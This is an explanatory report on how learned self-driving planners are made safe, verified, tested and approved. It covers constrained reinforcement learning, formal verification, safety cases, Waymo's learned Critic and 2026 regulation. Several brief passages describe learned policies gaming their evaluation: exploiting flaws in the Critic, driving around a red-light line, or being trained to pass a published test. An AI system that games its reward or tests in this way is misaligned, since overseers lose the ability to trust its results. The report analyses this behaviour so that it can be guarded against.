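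The replacement test that Nguyen and colleagues used would help show whether a driving model's stated reasons match what it does. Researchers could change a copy of the log to record the chosen gap in traffic as rejected, then see whether the car still pulls out.

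## Whether safety can be trained in, proved or made readable in advance

Even a faithful explanation covers only a decision the planner has already made. To find out before the car drives how the planner will act in new situations, developers can train it under a safety limit, prove properties of the finished network, or convert it into rules that people can check.

### A limit on average harm

An ordinary reward function lets a policy trade harm against progress. In GIGAFLOW, for example, reaching enough extra goals can make up for an extra collision. Constrained reinforcement learning takes harm out of the reward and limits it separately:

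maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here r is the reward at each step, c measures harm, γ is the discount, d is the limit on harm, and E means the average over many drives. Training commonly multiplies c by an adjustable weight and subtracts the result from r. The weight rises while average harm is above d and falls while it is below.

Because the limit applies to an average, it still permits rare disasters. Suppose the penalty is 1 for scraping a kerb and 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian, and the limit is 0.01 per drive. Ignoring the discount, a policy that scrapes a kerb once in 100 drives meets the limit exactly, and so does one that hits a pedestrian once in 100,000 drives. In 10,000 simulated drives, there is a 90% chance that the second policy hits nobody, so its average penalty appears to be zero.

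Developers can instead limit the average cost of the worst 0.1% of drives. By this measure the two policies differ, with costs of 1 and 10, but estimating it reliably takes far more simulation. Either limit covers only simulated traffic, so the true cost may be higher if real drivers cut in more often.

### Blocking unsafe actions during training

A policy trained this way learns to avoid violations partly by committing them. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that this is harmless in simulation but may be unacceptable in a real car. The alternative is to require every state the car enters to be safe, and to enforce this during training with a filter that replaces unsafe actions.

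However, the filter can stop the policy from learning. Suppose the car is close to a stationary lorry and the network proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² on one attempt and 3 m/s² on another. The filter replaces both with braking at 4 m/s², so the outcomes are identical and provide no information for training about which proposal was worse. The finished policy may then depend on its filter as heavily as Borquez and Fisac's racing policy did.

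Cao and colleagues blend the two actions instead of switching between them:

executed action = (1 − λ) × learned action + λ × safe action

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows. With λ = 0.5, the two proposals become braking at 1.5 and 0.5 m/s², so their outcomes differ and the network can learn from them. The tests used simulated control tasks and a real cart balancing a pole, not cars. Blending would need care in steering, because a path halfway between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right leads straight into it. Both kinds of intervention rely on an estimate of risk, which in traffic depends on assumptions about what other drivers will do.

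### Editing a policy only where it fails

Developers often start with a planner that already drives well and want to remove its remaining crashes. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, freeze the original planner and train a correction that acts only in some situations:

edited action = original action + g × correction

The gate g is either 0 or 1. Guan and Li call a situation feasible if the original policy would keep the car safe from there indefinitely. A situation is recoverable if the original policy would eventually crash, but a correction could first bring the car back to a feasible situation. The gate opens in recoverable situations and closes once the car is back in a feasible one. Reinforcement learning trains the correction to bring the car back quickly.

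The proof shows that the car never crashes as long as every disturbance leaves it in a feasible or recoverable situation. It assumes that the current situation and the car's action fully determine what happens next, including what other drivers do. It also assumes that the car can classify every situation correctly, but in practice two networks estimate the classes from simulated drives of limited length.

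Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. The original policy collided or left the road in 244 of them. For comparison, they retrained the whole network by reinforcement learning on the same kind of failures.

| Policy | Repaired (of 244) | Stayed safe (of 1,464) | Unsafe in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1,464 | 244 |
| Edited | 117 | 1,451 | 140 |
| Fully retrained | 111 | 871 | 726 |

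The reported 48% reduction in safety incidents counts only the repairs. Thirteen drives that had been safe became unsafe, probably because of errors in the estimated classes, so the net reduction is 43%. Full retraining nearly tripled the number of unsafe drives. It used only scenarios in which the original policy had failed, and including ordinary drives might have preserved more of the policy's safe driving. Even so, the result shows that a repair can badly damage the rest of a network's driving.

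In one scenario, the original policy slowed for a red light and collided with a car entering from the side. The edited policy sped up and passed with 0.53 metres to spare. Training counted only collisions and leaving the road as failures, so it would not have penalised running the red light. The other car replayed its recorded movements, so it couldn't react.

### Proving what a network can output

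Formal verification calculates what a network could output for every input in a range, including inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose a single neuron sets the braking rate in m/s²:

braking = max(0, 0.5 × speed − 0.2 × gap + 1)

The speed is between 9 and 11 m/s and the gap is between 18 and 22 metres. Braking ranges from 4.5 − 4.4 + 1 = 1.1 m/s² at the lowest speed and largest gap to 5.5 − 3.6 + 1 = 2.9 m/s² at the highest speed and smallest gap. If the requirement is at least 1 m/s² of braking throughout this range, the calculation proves that the neuron meets it.

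A verifier can pass such intervals through a whole network layer by layer, but they soon become too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give a small example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and another x₁ − x₂, so each result lies between −2 and 2. If a third neuron adds these results, interval arithmetic gives a range from −4 to 4. But x₂ cancels out, leaving 2x₁, so the true range is −2 to 2.

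A better method, CROWN, writes each bound as a formula in the original inputs, which lets it detect the cancellation. Verifiers can also split the input range into pieces and bound each piece separately, but in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially with the size of the network. If the bound is still too wide, the verifier returns "unknown", which doesn't mean the network is unsafe.

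*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks that current verifiers attempt. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. But the two networks in a vision transformer benchmark had at most 76,000, because its designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow. None of the tasks it describes involved a car's driving policy. Eight of the 13 verifiers entered gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer, including the winner, which gave one and solved 3,164 tasks in the main track.

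### The largest driving networks verified so far

In 2025, *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* put the practical limit for formal verification at a few hundred neurons, when many planners had millions. It proposed verifying a small controller that follows the planner's trajectories, rather than verifying the planner itself. Verification can handle much larger networks for a single decision than for a whole drive, where each decision changes the next input. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) warns that a policy can pass the check at every step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate.

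The largest driving network anyone has verified appears to have 101,888 neurons. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (*Testing Between the Test Cases*, 2026) trained it and three smaller ones to steer from camera images in the CARLA simulator. The car drove at a constant 20 mph, and the networks didn't steer through junctions.

Camera images are difficult to verify because fog or darkness changes almost every pixel. A range wide enough to include a night scene would also include countless images that no camera could produce. Ghalan and colleagues therefore rendered the same view in clear weather and in fog, and verified only the blends between them:

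image = clear + s × (fog − clear), with s between 0 and 1

This leaves the verifier with one unknown number for each view. The researchers bounded the steering change at positions along the route and averaged it over the lap. The limit was about 0.84 degrees, the steady error that would carry the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds.

On the simulated highway, the verifier's result matched the test drive in all six cases where the weather wasn't clear. On the city road, the largest network stayed in its lane in fog, at night and in low sun, but the verifier certified it only for low sun. For fog and night, the verifier found that the average would exceed the limit if the strength of the condition varied in certain ways from one position to the next, and no test drive had included such variation.

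Ghalan and colleagues also report a failure "between the test cases". A network trained only in clear weather had an average error on the city road of 69% of the limit in full fog, but 101% when the fog was at 41% strength. They infer that testing only in full fog would have missed the problem. But the car left its lane in full fog, even though its average error there was within the limit. Intermediate fog can't explain that failure, so the limit on average error was itself inadequate to detect it.

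One possible reason is averaging, since a large error to the left at one bend can cancel a large error to the right at another. A limit on average cost has the same weakness. The car may also have drifted to positions whose images the verifier hadn't covered. The researchers had tried judging each network by its worst single image, but that rejected networks that drove cleanly.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, verified a camera-based emergency braking system over many steps. They replaced the camera with a small network that generates an image from the car's state and conditions such as lighting. The verifier could then follow the whole loop from state to image to braking to the next state.

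With an existing image generator and greyscale images, the new verifier either proved each starting state safe or found a possible crash nearby. The best earlier verifier had left 38% of states unresolved. With colour images and a generator built for the study, the new verifier resolved over 80%. These proofs apply to a real car only as far as the generated images match what its camera would record.

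An end-to-end model for city driving is much harder to verify. It may use several cameras, remember earlier images and combine information through attention, and it must respond to many other road users. Marzari and colleagues list memory, attention and interacting agents as open problems, and note that most methods assume known dynamics. To prove that a left turn is safe, a verifier would need a model of every image the cameras could capture at the junction and every move an oncoming driver could make, which faster computers alone wouldn't provide.

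### Turning a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Engineers can fit one to a trained network as follows:

1. Let the network drive in simulation, and record each situation and the network's decision.
2. Find the question that best separates the different decisions.
3. Repeat this within each branch until the tree reaches a size limit.
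4. Improve the tree with DAgger, letting the tree drive and using the network as the expert.
5. Prune branches that make little difference.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) focuses on the last step, pruning, because larger trees are harder to read. A tree ten yes-or-no questions deep can have 1,024 endings.

Suppose the network made 1,000 decisions at an unprotected left turn, waiting in 600 cases and going in 400. The best first question for the tree is whether the oncoming car will arrive within 4.5 seconds. If it will, the tree outputs "wait", which matches the network in 490 of 500 cases. If not, the next question is whether a pedestrian is near the crossing. If there is one, the tree outputs "wait", which matches the network in 100 of 105 cases. Otherwise it outputs "go", which matches in 385 of 395.

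This decision tree agrees with the network 97.5% of the time, and anyone can check it. If the turn takes four seconds, the tree leaves half a second to spare, provided the oncoming driver doesn't speed up. But in ten cases the network waited and the tree would turn. If those were the ten cases with a cyclist crossing, the tree has lost the network's most important behaviour, which was waiting for the cyclist.

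As with CW-Net, the explanation is therefore reliable only if the readable version, the tree, controls the car. If the network does, a reviewer who approves the tree has approved a different planner, and the two may differ in rare situations that barely affect their agreement rate. Engineers who let the tree control the car have to run new safety tests on it.

On simple tasks, a readable controller can perform almost as well as a neural one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) converted a neural controller into a tree of limited depth that still succeeded in every trial. The paper didn't test driving and mentions it only as a possible use, in which a network would handle perception and a tree would act as a safety layer for planning. Comparable figures for city driving are scarce.

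### Learning the rules directly

Engineers can also produce readable rules without first training a network to drive. In a University of Waterloo thesis, *Autonomous Driving System Rule Learning Using Expert-Defined Causality*, an expert lists requirements, anticipates how the car might violate them, and writes a template rule for each cause. The car then drives in simulation. Whenever it violates a requirement, the matching template labels the situation with the correct behaviour, and the system learns from these examples when the rule should apply.

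An early prototype that learned from an expert's examples drove 110 km in Waterloo. This shows that the approach can run in a real car, but it is almost no evidence about the crash rate. In CARLA, the later version outperformed InterFuser, an end-to-end model, even when it used InterFuser's perception software. This agrees with Look's finding that readable planners can work with imperfect perception. However, both systems were scored on the requirements that the rules had been trained to meet, using routes generated for the thesis after the public leaderboard became unavailable. The method also depends on the expert's foresight, because the system can't learn to correct a violation unless someone has written a template for it.

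## How testing and safety cases support approval

Nobody can yet prove that a learned planner will drive safely through a city, but regulators still have to decide whether it may carry passengers. They increasingly ask the manufacturer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of new United Nations rules, lists the parts of a safety case as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops at red lights". The evidence might be test results, and the argument explains why those results support the claim.

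Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* says that a company must justify its methods of measurement and its acceptance criteria, meaning the results it counts as good enough. Without this justification, a company could pass by choosing an easy test.

### One branch of a safety case

Take the claim "the car yields to pedestrians at unmarked crossings". In much of the US, pedestrians have priority where a pavement would continue across a junction, even with no paint on the road. The claim depends on several smaller ones:

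| Smaller claim | Evidence for a learned planner | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the pedestrian in time | Detection tests at different distances and in different light | It detects wheelchair users late |
| The planner then yields | Simulated encounters, with and without the pedestrian | It was responding to another car's brake lights |
| The tests resemble the city's crossings | Comparison with recorded crossings | A new district has far more parked vans |
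| Simulated results hold on the road | The same manoeuvres on a track and in simulation | The real car needs longer to stop |
| The company would notice a change | Monitoring of the fleet | Outsiders find failures that the company missed |

Suppose the planner yields in all 6,000 simulated encounters. By the 3/n rule used earlier for deaths, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,000, so a fleet that meets 10,000 such pedestrians a week might fail to yield five times a week. It is easy to simulate 300,000 encounters, and if the planner yielded in all of them, the limit would fall to 1 in 100,000. The weak points of the argument would then be the third and fourth claims, because more simulation can't show that the simulated crossings are realistic.

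A reviewer can find some gaps in a rule-based planner by reading its rules. If a rule requires the car to stop when a pedestrian is entering a crossing on the map, the reviewer can see without testing that it ignores unmarked crossings. In a learned planner, the same gap appears only if someone tests for it. Once engineers extend the rule to every junction, the reviewer can work out what it requires for any pedestrian the perception software reports. Tests then mainly have to confirm that the code follows the rule and that other rules don't interfere.

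Being able to read the planner replaces some of the evidence for one of the five claims, and the other four rows stay almost the same. A readable planner can still receive a late detection, and a network may well determine whether the pedestrian counts as "entering". Waymo's school bus fault appeared when a new prediction method changed the input to an existing feature.

Events on the road can also show, after approval, that a claim in a safety case is wrong. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. According to Holland & Knight (2026), its examples included cars that drove into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and flashing lights. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", not a rare edge case. A developer that claims in its safety case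 that its cars handle emergency scenes would have to revise the claim or fix the cars.

### Choosing the scenes

Most of the evidence in such a case comes from scenario testing. Engineers build a catalogue of scene types from recordings, crash reports and imagination. For each type, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, they list the variables, including the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the width of the gap. Six variables with ten values each give a million versions of the scene.

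Testers can search for failures instead of running every version of a scenario. They might start with a version in which the car stops two metres from a pedestrian, then repeatedly make small changes to the variables, keeping any that reduce the distance, until the car hits the pedestrian. This finds faults quickly, but it can't measure how common they are, because it deliberately looks where failures are likely.

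To estimate a rate, engineers weight each type of scene by how often it occurs:

failure rate = Σ (share of encounters of type i) × (failure rate in type i)

Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out from behind a van. A developer tests that scene 5,000 times and the car fails 50 times. The developer also runs 5,000 tests of ordinary crossings, and the car never fails. The raw failure rate across all the tests is 0.5%, but weighting each scene by how often it occurs on the road gives an estimated rate of 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000.

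That estimate is too optimistic. Zero failures in 5,000 ordinary tests is consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 5,000, or 60 in 100,000. Ordinary crossings could therefore add up to sixty times the known risk from vans, even though the vans caused every failure. The developer needs many more ordinary tests before claiming a rate close to 1 in 100,000.

The weights are also specific to one city, and a scene that nobody thought of has a weight of zero. Official catalogues can also have such gaps. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) complained that the tests in a draft EU regulation focused mainly on other vehicles, although the regulation would cover cities with many pedestrians and cyclists.

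### Whether the simulator resembles the road

Engineers check a simulator by running the same manoeuvre in simulation and on a track. If the simulated car stops one metre short of a pedestrian but the real car needs 1.5 metres more to stop, the real car would hit the pedestrian even though the simulated car passed the test. The same error would not change the result of a test with ten metres to spare. A search for failures produces mostly close calls, so it needs a more accurate simulator than ordinary testing does.

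Human behaviour is harder to simulate than a car's brakes. Developers can compare simulated pedestrians with recordings of real ones, for example in how long they hesitate at the kerb, but recordings contain few near misses, and staging them with real pedestrians would be unethical. The choice of behaviour model can also determine a test's result. When Peng and colleagues replaced nuPlan's simple traffic model with a learned one, the ranking of two planners reversed on the hard scenarios.

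UN rules require manufacturers to combine simulation, controlled testing and real-world data, because no single method is enough (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation*, 2026).

### Waymo's learned critic

Waymo's cars travel millions of miles a week and tens of billions more in simulation, far more than people could watch. Waymo uses an AI model called the Critic to find bad driving in both, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, so that its engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. The company warns that without a good critic, the driving model risks being evaluated only by its own judgment.

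The Critic only partly removes that risk. Waymo trains one large network, called a foundation model, and then adapts it into the driving model, the simulator and the Critic. If the foundation model represents people on mobility scooters poorly, the car may fail to yield to them, the simulator may rarely generate them, and the Critic may not flag the failure.

For example, suppose the car makes a serious mistake in 1 of 10,000 encounters. If the Critic misses 5% of serious mistakes, whatever their cause, 1 encounter in 200,000 contains a mistake that nobody notices. If the Critic shares the car's blind spots and so misses 60% of the car's mistakes, this rises to about 1 in 17,000, twelve times as many. A test on human drivers' mistakes might still show that the Critic catches 95%.

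Waymo also uses the Critic in training, where it and the simulator provide the rewards and penalties for reinforcement learning. The Critic later helps verify that a fix worked. A policy trained this way may learn to exploit flaws in the Critic, much as the policy trained on a map of Tartu learned to drive around the line at a red light. If it does, a good result from the Critic is weaker evidence that the fix worked.

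Waymo partly addresses this problem by having its foundation model produce an explicit description of objects and roads alongside its unreadable internal numbers. The description gives the Critic signals that Waymo can verify. For example, a program can calculate whether two objects' outlines overlapped without relying on a neural network's judgment, provided the description includes both objects. Waymo also makes the release of new software depend on its wider safety framework. Its accounts don't give the Critic's error rate on the driving model's own mistakes, which is the number an outside assessor would most need. An assessor could estimate it by having people review a random sample of drives that the Critic had passed. Outside reports also help, such as the Austin school district's records of school bus violations.

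### Testing again after retraining

This evidence applies only to the version of the planner that engineers tested. Retraining a network to fix one problem can also change how it behaves in unrelated scenes, because the same parameters affect many decisions.

Suppose a network brakes the car when w × f is above 0.6, where f measures how much a scene resembles someone about to step off the kerb and w is a number set by training. f is 0.9 for people waiting at a bus stop and 0.8 for a pedestrian at an unmarked crossing. With w = 1, the car brakes for both. Engineers then retrain the network on bus stop scenes so that the car won't brake there, and w falls to 0.6. w × f is now 0.54 at the bus stop, so the car drives past. But it is 0.48 at the crossing, so the car no longer yields to the pedestrian either.

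A real network has millions of such numbers and could learn to separate the two scenes, but training does little to make it do so if the new data contain only bus stops. The damage can be large. In Guan and Li's experiment, full retraining nearly tripled the number of unsafe drives.

Regression testing means running the old tests again on a new version of the driving software. The total number of failures can fall even when an update causes new ones. If it falls from 40 to 30 in 10,000 scenes, the update may have fixed ten failures and caused none, or fixed 25 and caused 15. Engineers therefore compare the versions scene by scene. They can also look for large changes in the planned trajectory in scenes that both versions passed, since a car that now brakes half a second later may be close to failing.

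A regression test can show that particular abilities still work after the update. It can also put an upper limit on the rate of new failures in scenes like those tested, as long as the developer keeps the test scenes out of the training data. For instance, 30,000 new encounters at unmarked crossings without a failure would put the rate at no more than about 1 in 10,000. The test can't show that nothing else changed. Waymo's tests would have caught the school bus fault before release only if they had included a stopped bus and a car that the new prediction method treated as blocking it.

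Rule-based planners also need regression tests, because their rules interact. But engineers can see which lines of code changed, and often which functions use them, so they can concentrate the tests on those parts. When a network is fully retrained, they have no comparable way to tell which behaviours are unaffected.

Engineers can partly guard against gaps in the test set by running the new version silently in cars that the old version drives and examining every case where the two disagree. This test is open-loop, meaning the new version's decisions don't affect the car, so it can't show what would have happened next if the new version had been driving. Engineers can observe this by releasing the new version gradually, starting with a few cars, at some risk to the people around them.

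### What the standards require

Three engineering standards shape what goes into a safety case for a learned planner. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous products in general. It lists topics that the safety case must address but sets no pass mark for driving. For learned components, the developer has to argue that the training and test data are adequate, that the component can handle variations in its input, and that later changes to what it has learned won't compromise safety. UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service.

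Near misses might indicate crash risk. In October 2026, the European Commission presented tests of two possible indicators, distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision, on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on that indicator than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving, so 0.5 would be chance. Both indicators are useful, but crashes are so rare that most alarms from either one would still come from normal driving.

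ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A camera may work perfectly while the software mistakes a painted pedestrian for a real one. The standard calls such weaknesses functional insufficiencies, the term NHTSA used in its letter. Developers have to reduce known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies these ideas to AI in road vehicles. It covers how developers specify, collect and check data, look for errors in a trained model, and monitor the model in use. None of the three standards requires that people be able to understand how the network makes decisions. Developers can use both explanations and tests as evidence.

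### The law in late 2026

The most important change in 2026 came on 24 June, when the United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted two texts with a common technical basis. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. UN Regulation 185 is for the EU, Japan and other places where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and it binds the countries that apply it. A parallel Global Technical Regulation is a template that the US, China and others can adopt through their own rules.

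Regulation 185 isn't yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

The rules require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A proposed guidance text summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers explain how they define a competent and careful driver, without any presumption that one approach is better. This flexibility suits very different designs, but two companies could meet the standard with different definitions, so much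 depends on how critically the authority reviews each safety case.

The European Commission's existing regulation on fully automated vehicles sets performance requirements and tests, and also requires manufacturers to provide documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. According to Inside Global Tech, the EU will probably bring the UN regulation into its own approval system. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for authorising vehicles, licensing operators and supervising cars in use. Gardner reports that much of the detailed regulation is still to come, and that the UK will probably align its technical requirements with the UN's.

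China has gone further towards fixed requirements. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, covers cars that drive themselves under some conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires manufacturers to carry out simulation, field and road tests. In March, IGARR's *China* (2026) described a version that combined an assessment of the safety case with conformity tests. China's representative told the UN group that the national rules build on the UN draft but add more detailed provisions.

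The US has no federal safety standard for automated driving. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that work on performance requirements began in March. By law, NHTSA must state such requirements in objective terms and provide objective test procedures. Results from these tests would be easier to compare than safety cases, but a developer could train a planner to pass a published test without improving how it drives elsewhere. For now, NHTSA relies mostly on crash reports, investigations and recalls. It is also replacing its voluntary guidance from 2017, and the new version may include a chapter on safety cases.

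California approved stricter rules in April 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a description of a safety case that covers "artificial intelligence safety" as well as more traditional topics, and the department may consult outside experts. For an ordinary car, the manufacturer must also have completed at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads. Human drivers would average only 0.19 injury crashes over that distance, at Waymo's benchmark rate of 3.77 per million miles. Testing over 50,000 miles can therefore reveal serious driving faults but can't establish a crash rate, so approval has to depend mostly on the safety case.

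### Records or explanations

None of these rules appears to require a planner to explain its individual decisions. The UN rules require cars to store safety-relevant data. California requires cars to record the status and operation of their sensors in the 30 seconds before a collision. If a car hit a pedestrian, such records could help show whether the sensors were working, but they wouldn't show whether the planner had been relying on the brake lights of the car in front.

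The Dutch research institute TNO, by contrast, calls clear cause and effect crucial for certification in Europe. In TNO's *Context-aware motion planning crucial for future of automated driving* (2024), its consultant Jochem Brouwer argues that running simulations doesn't necessarily make a deep-learning system more predictable. TNO promotes a hybrid planner that offers clear cause and effect, but the technology-neutral UN rules adopted since then don't require that clarity. TNO's argument is stronger for investigations than for approval, because a developer may be able to show by testing that a planner rarely fails, yet be unable to establish why it failed in a particular case.

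Japan has raised the same problem at the UN. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's October 2026 paper on end-to-end systems lists limited visibility into decisions and difficulty in reproducing behaviour and finding the root causes of accidents. Japan proposes that the UN group consider specific requirements for such systems. GlobalAutoRegs lists the topic on the agenda for the group's meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December. Final drafts of amendments are expected by January 2029, according to a work plan summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

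### Who judges the safety case

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a principal author of UL 4600, has argued for years that the quality of a safety case depends on the people who try to find fault with it. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), he and Michael Wagner argued that test driving alone can't establish safety, and that learned systems are especially hard to validate because people generally can't read what they have learned. Koopman proposes a broader safety case with independent assessment, so he doesn't treat readability as the only route to approval.

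He also objects to approving cars just because they crash less than people on average. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), he argues that a good average can hide a transfer of risk to vulnerable people, and that it doesn't excuse driving that would be negligent in a human. If a fleet cut total road deaths from 100 to 50 but raised pedestrian deaths from 15 to 25, many people would reject it.

Waymo can reply that its crash data also show large reductions for pedestrians and cyclists. That is a good answer for those groups, but crash data don't capture faults that cause no collisions, such as the one with school buses. Waymo also argues that safety cases give regulators an "unprecedented line of sight" into a company's reasoning, and that its own assessments continue after launch. Waymo's blueprint explains how to build and check a case, but a reader can't use it to check the evidence for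 any particular release.

US politicians are considering how much of this judgement to leave to companies. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* describes a House bill that would rely on a manufacturer-led safety case for self-driving lorries instead of a federally driven standard. NHTSA has also started a three-year, $5 million consortium with an industry standards body to develop performance standards. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, responded that the consortium's work should not replace binding federal rules. Developers know their systems best and have to write the safety case, but they also profit from its approval. A regulator that relies on evidence about behaviour therefore needs the staff and legal power to demand the results of failed tests as well as successful ones, and to run some tests itself.
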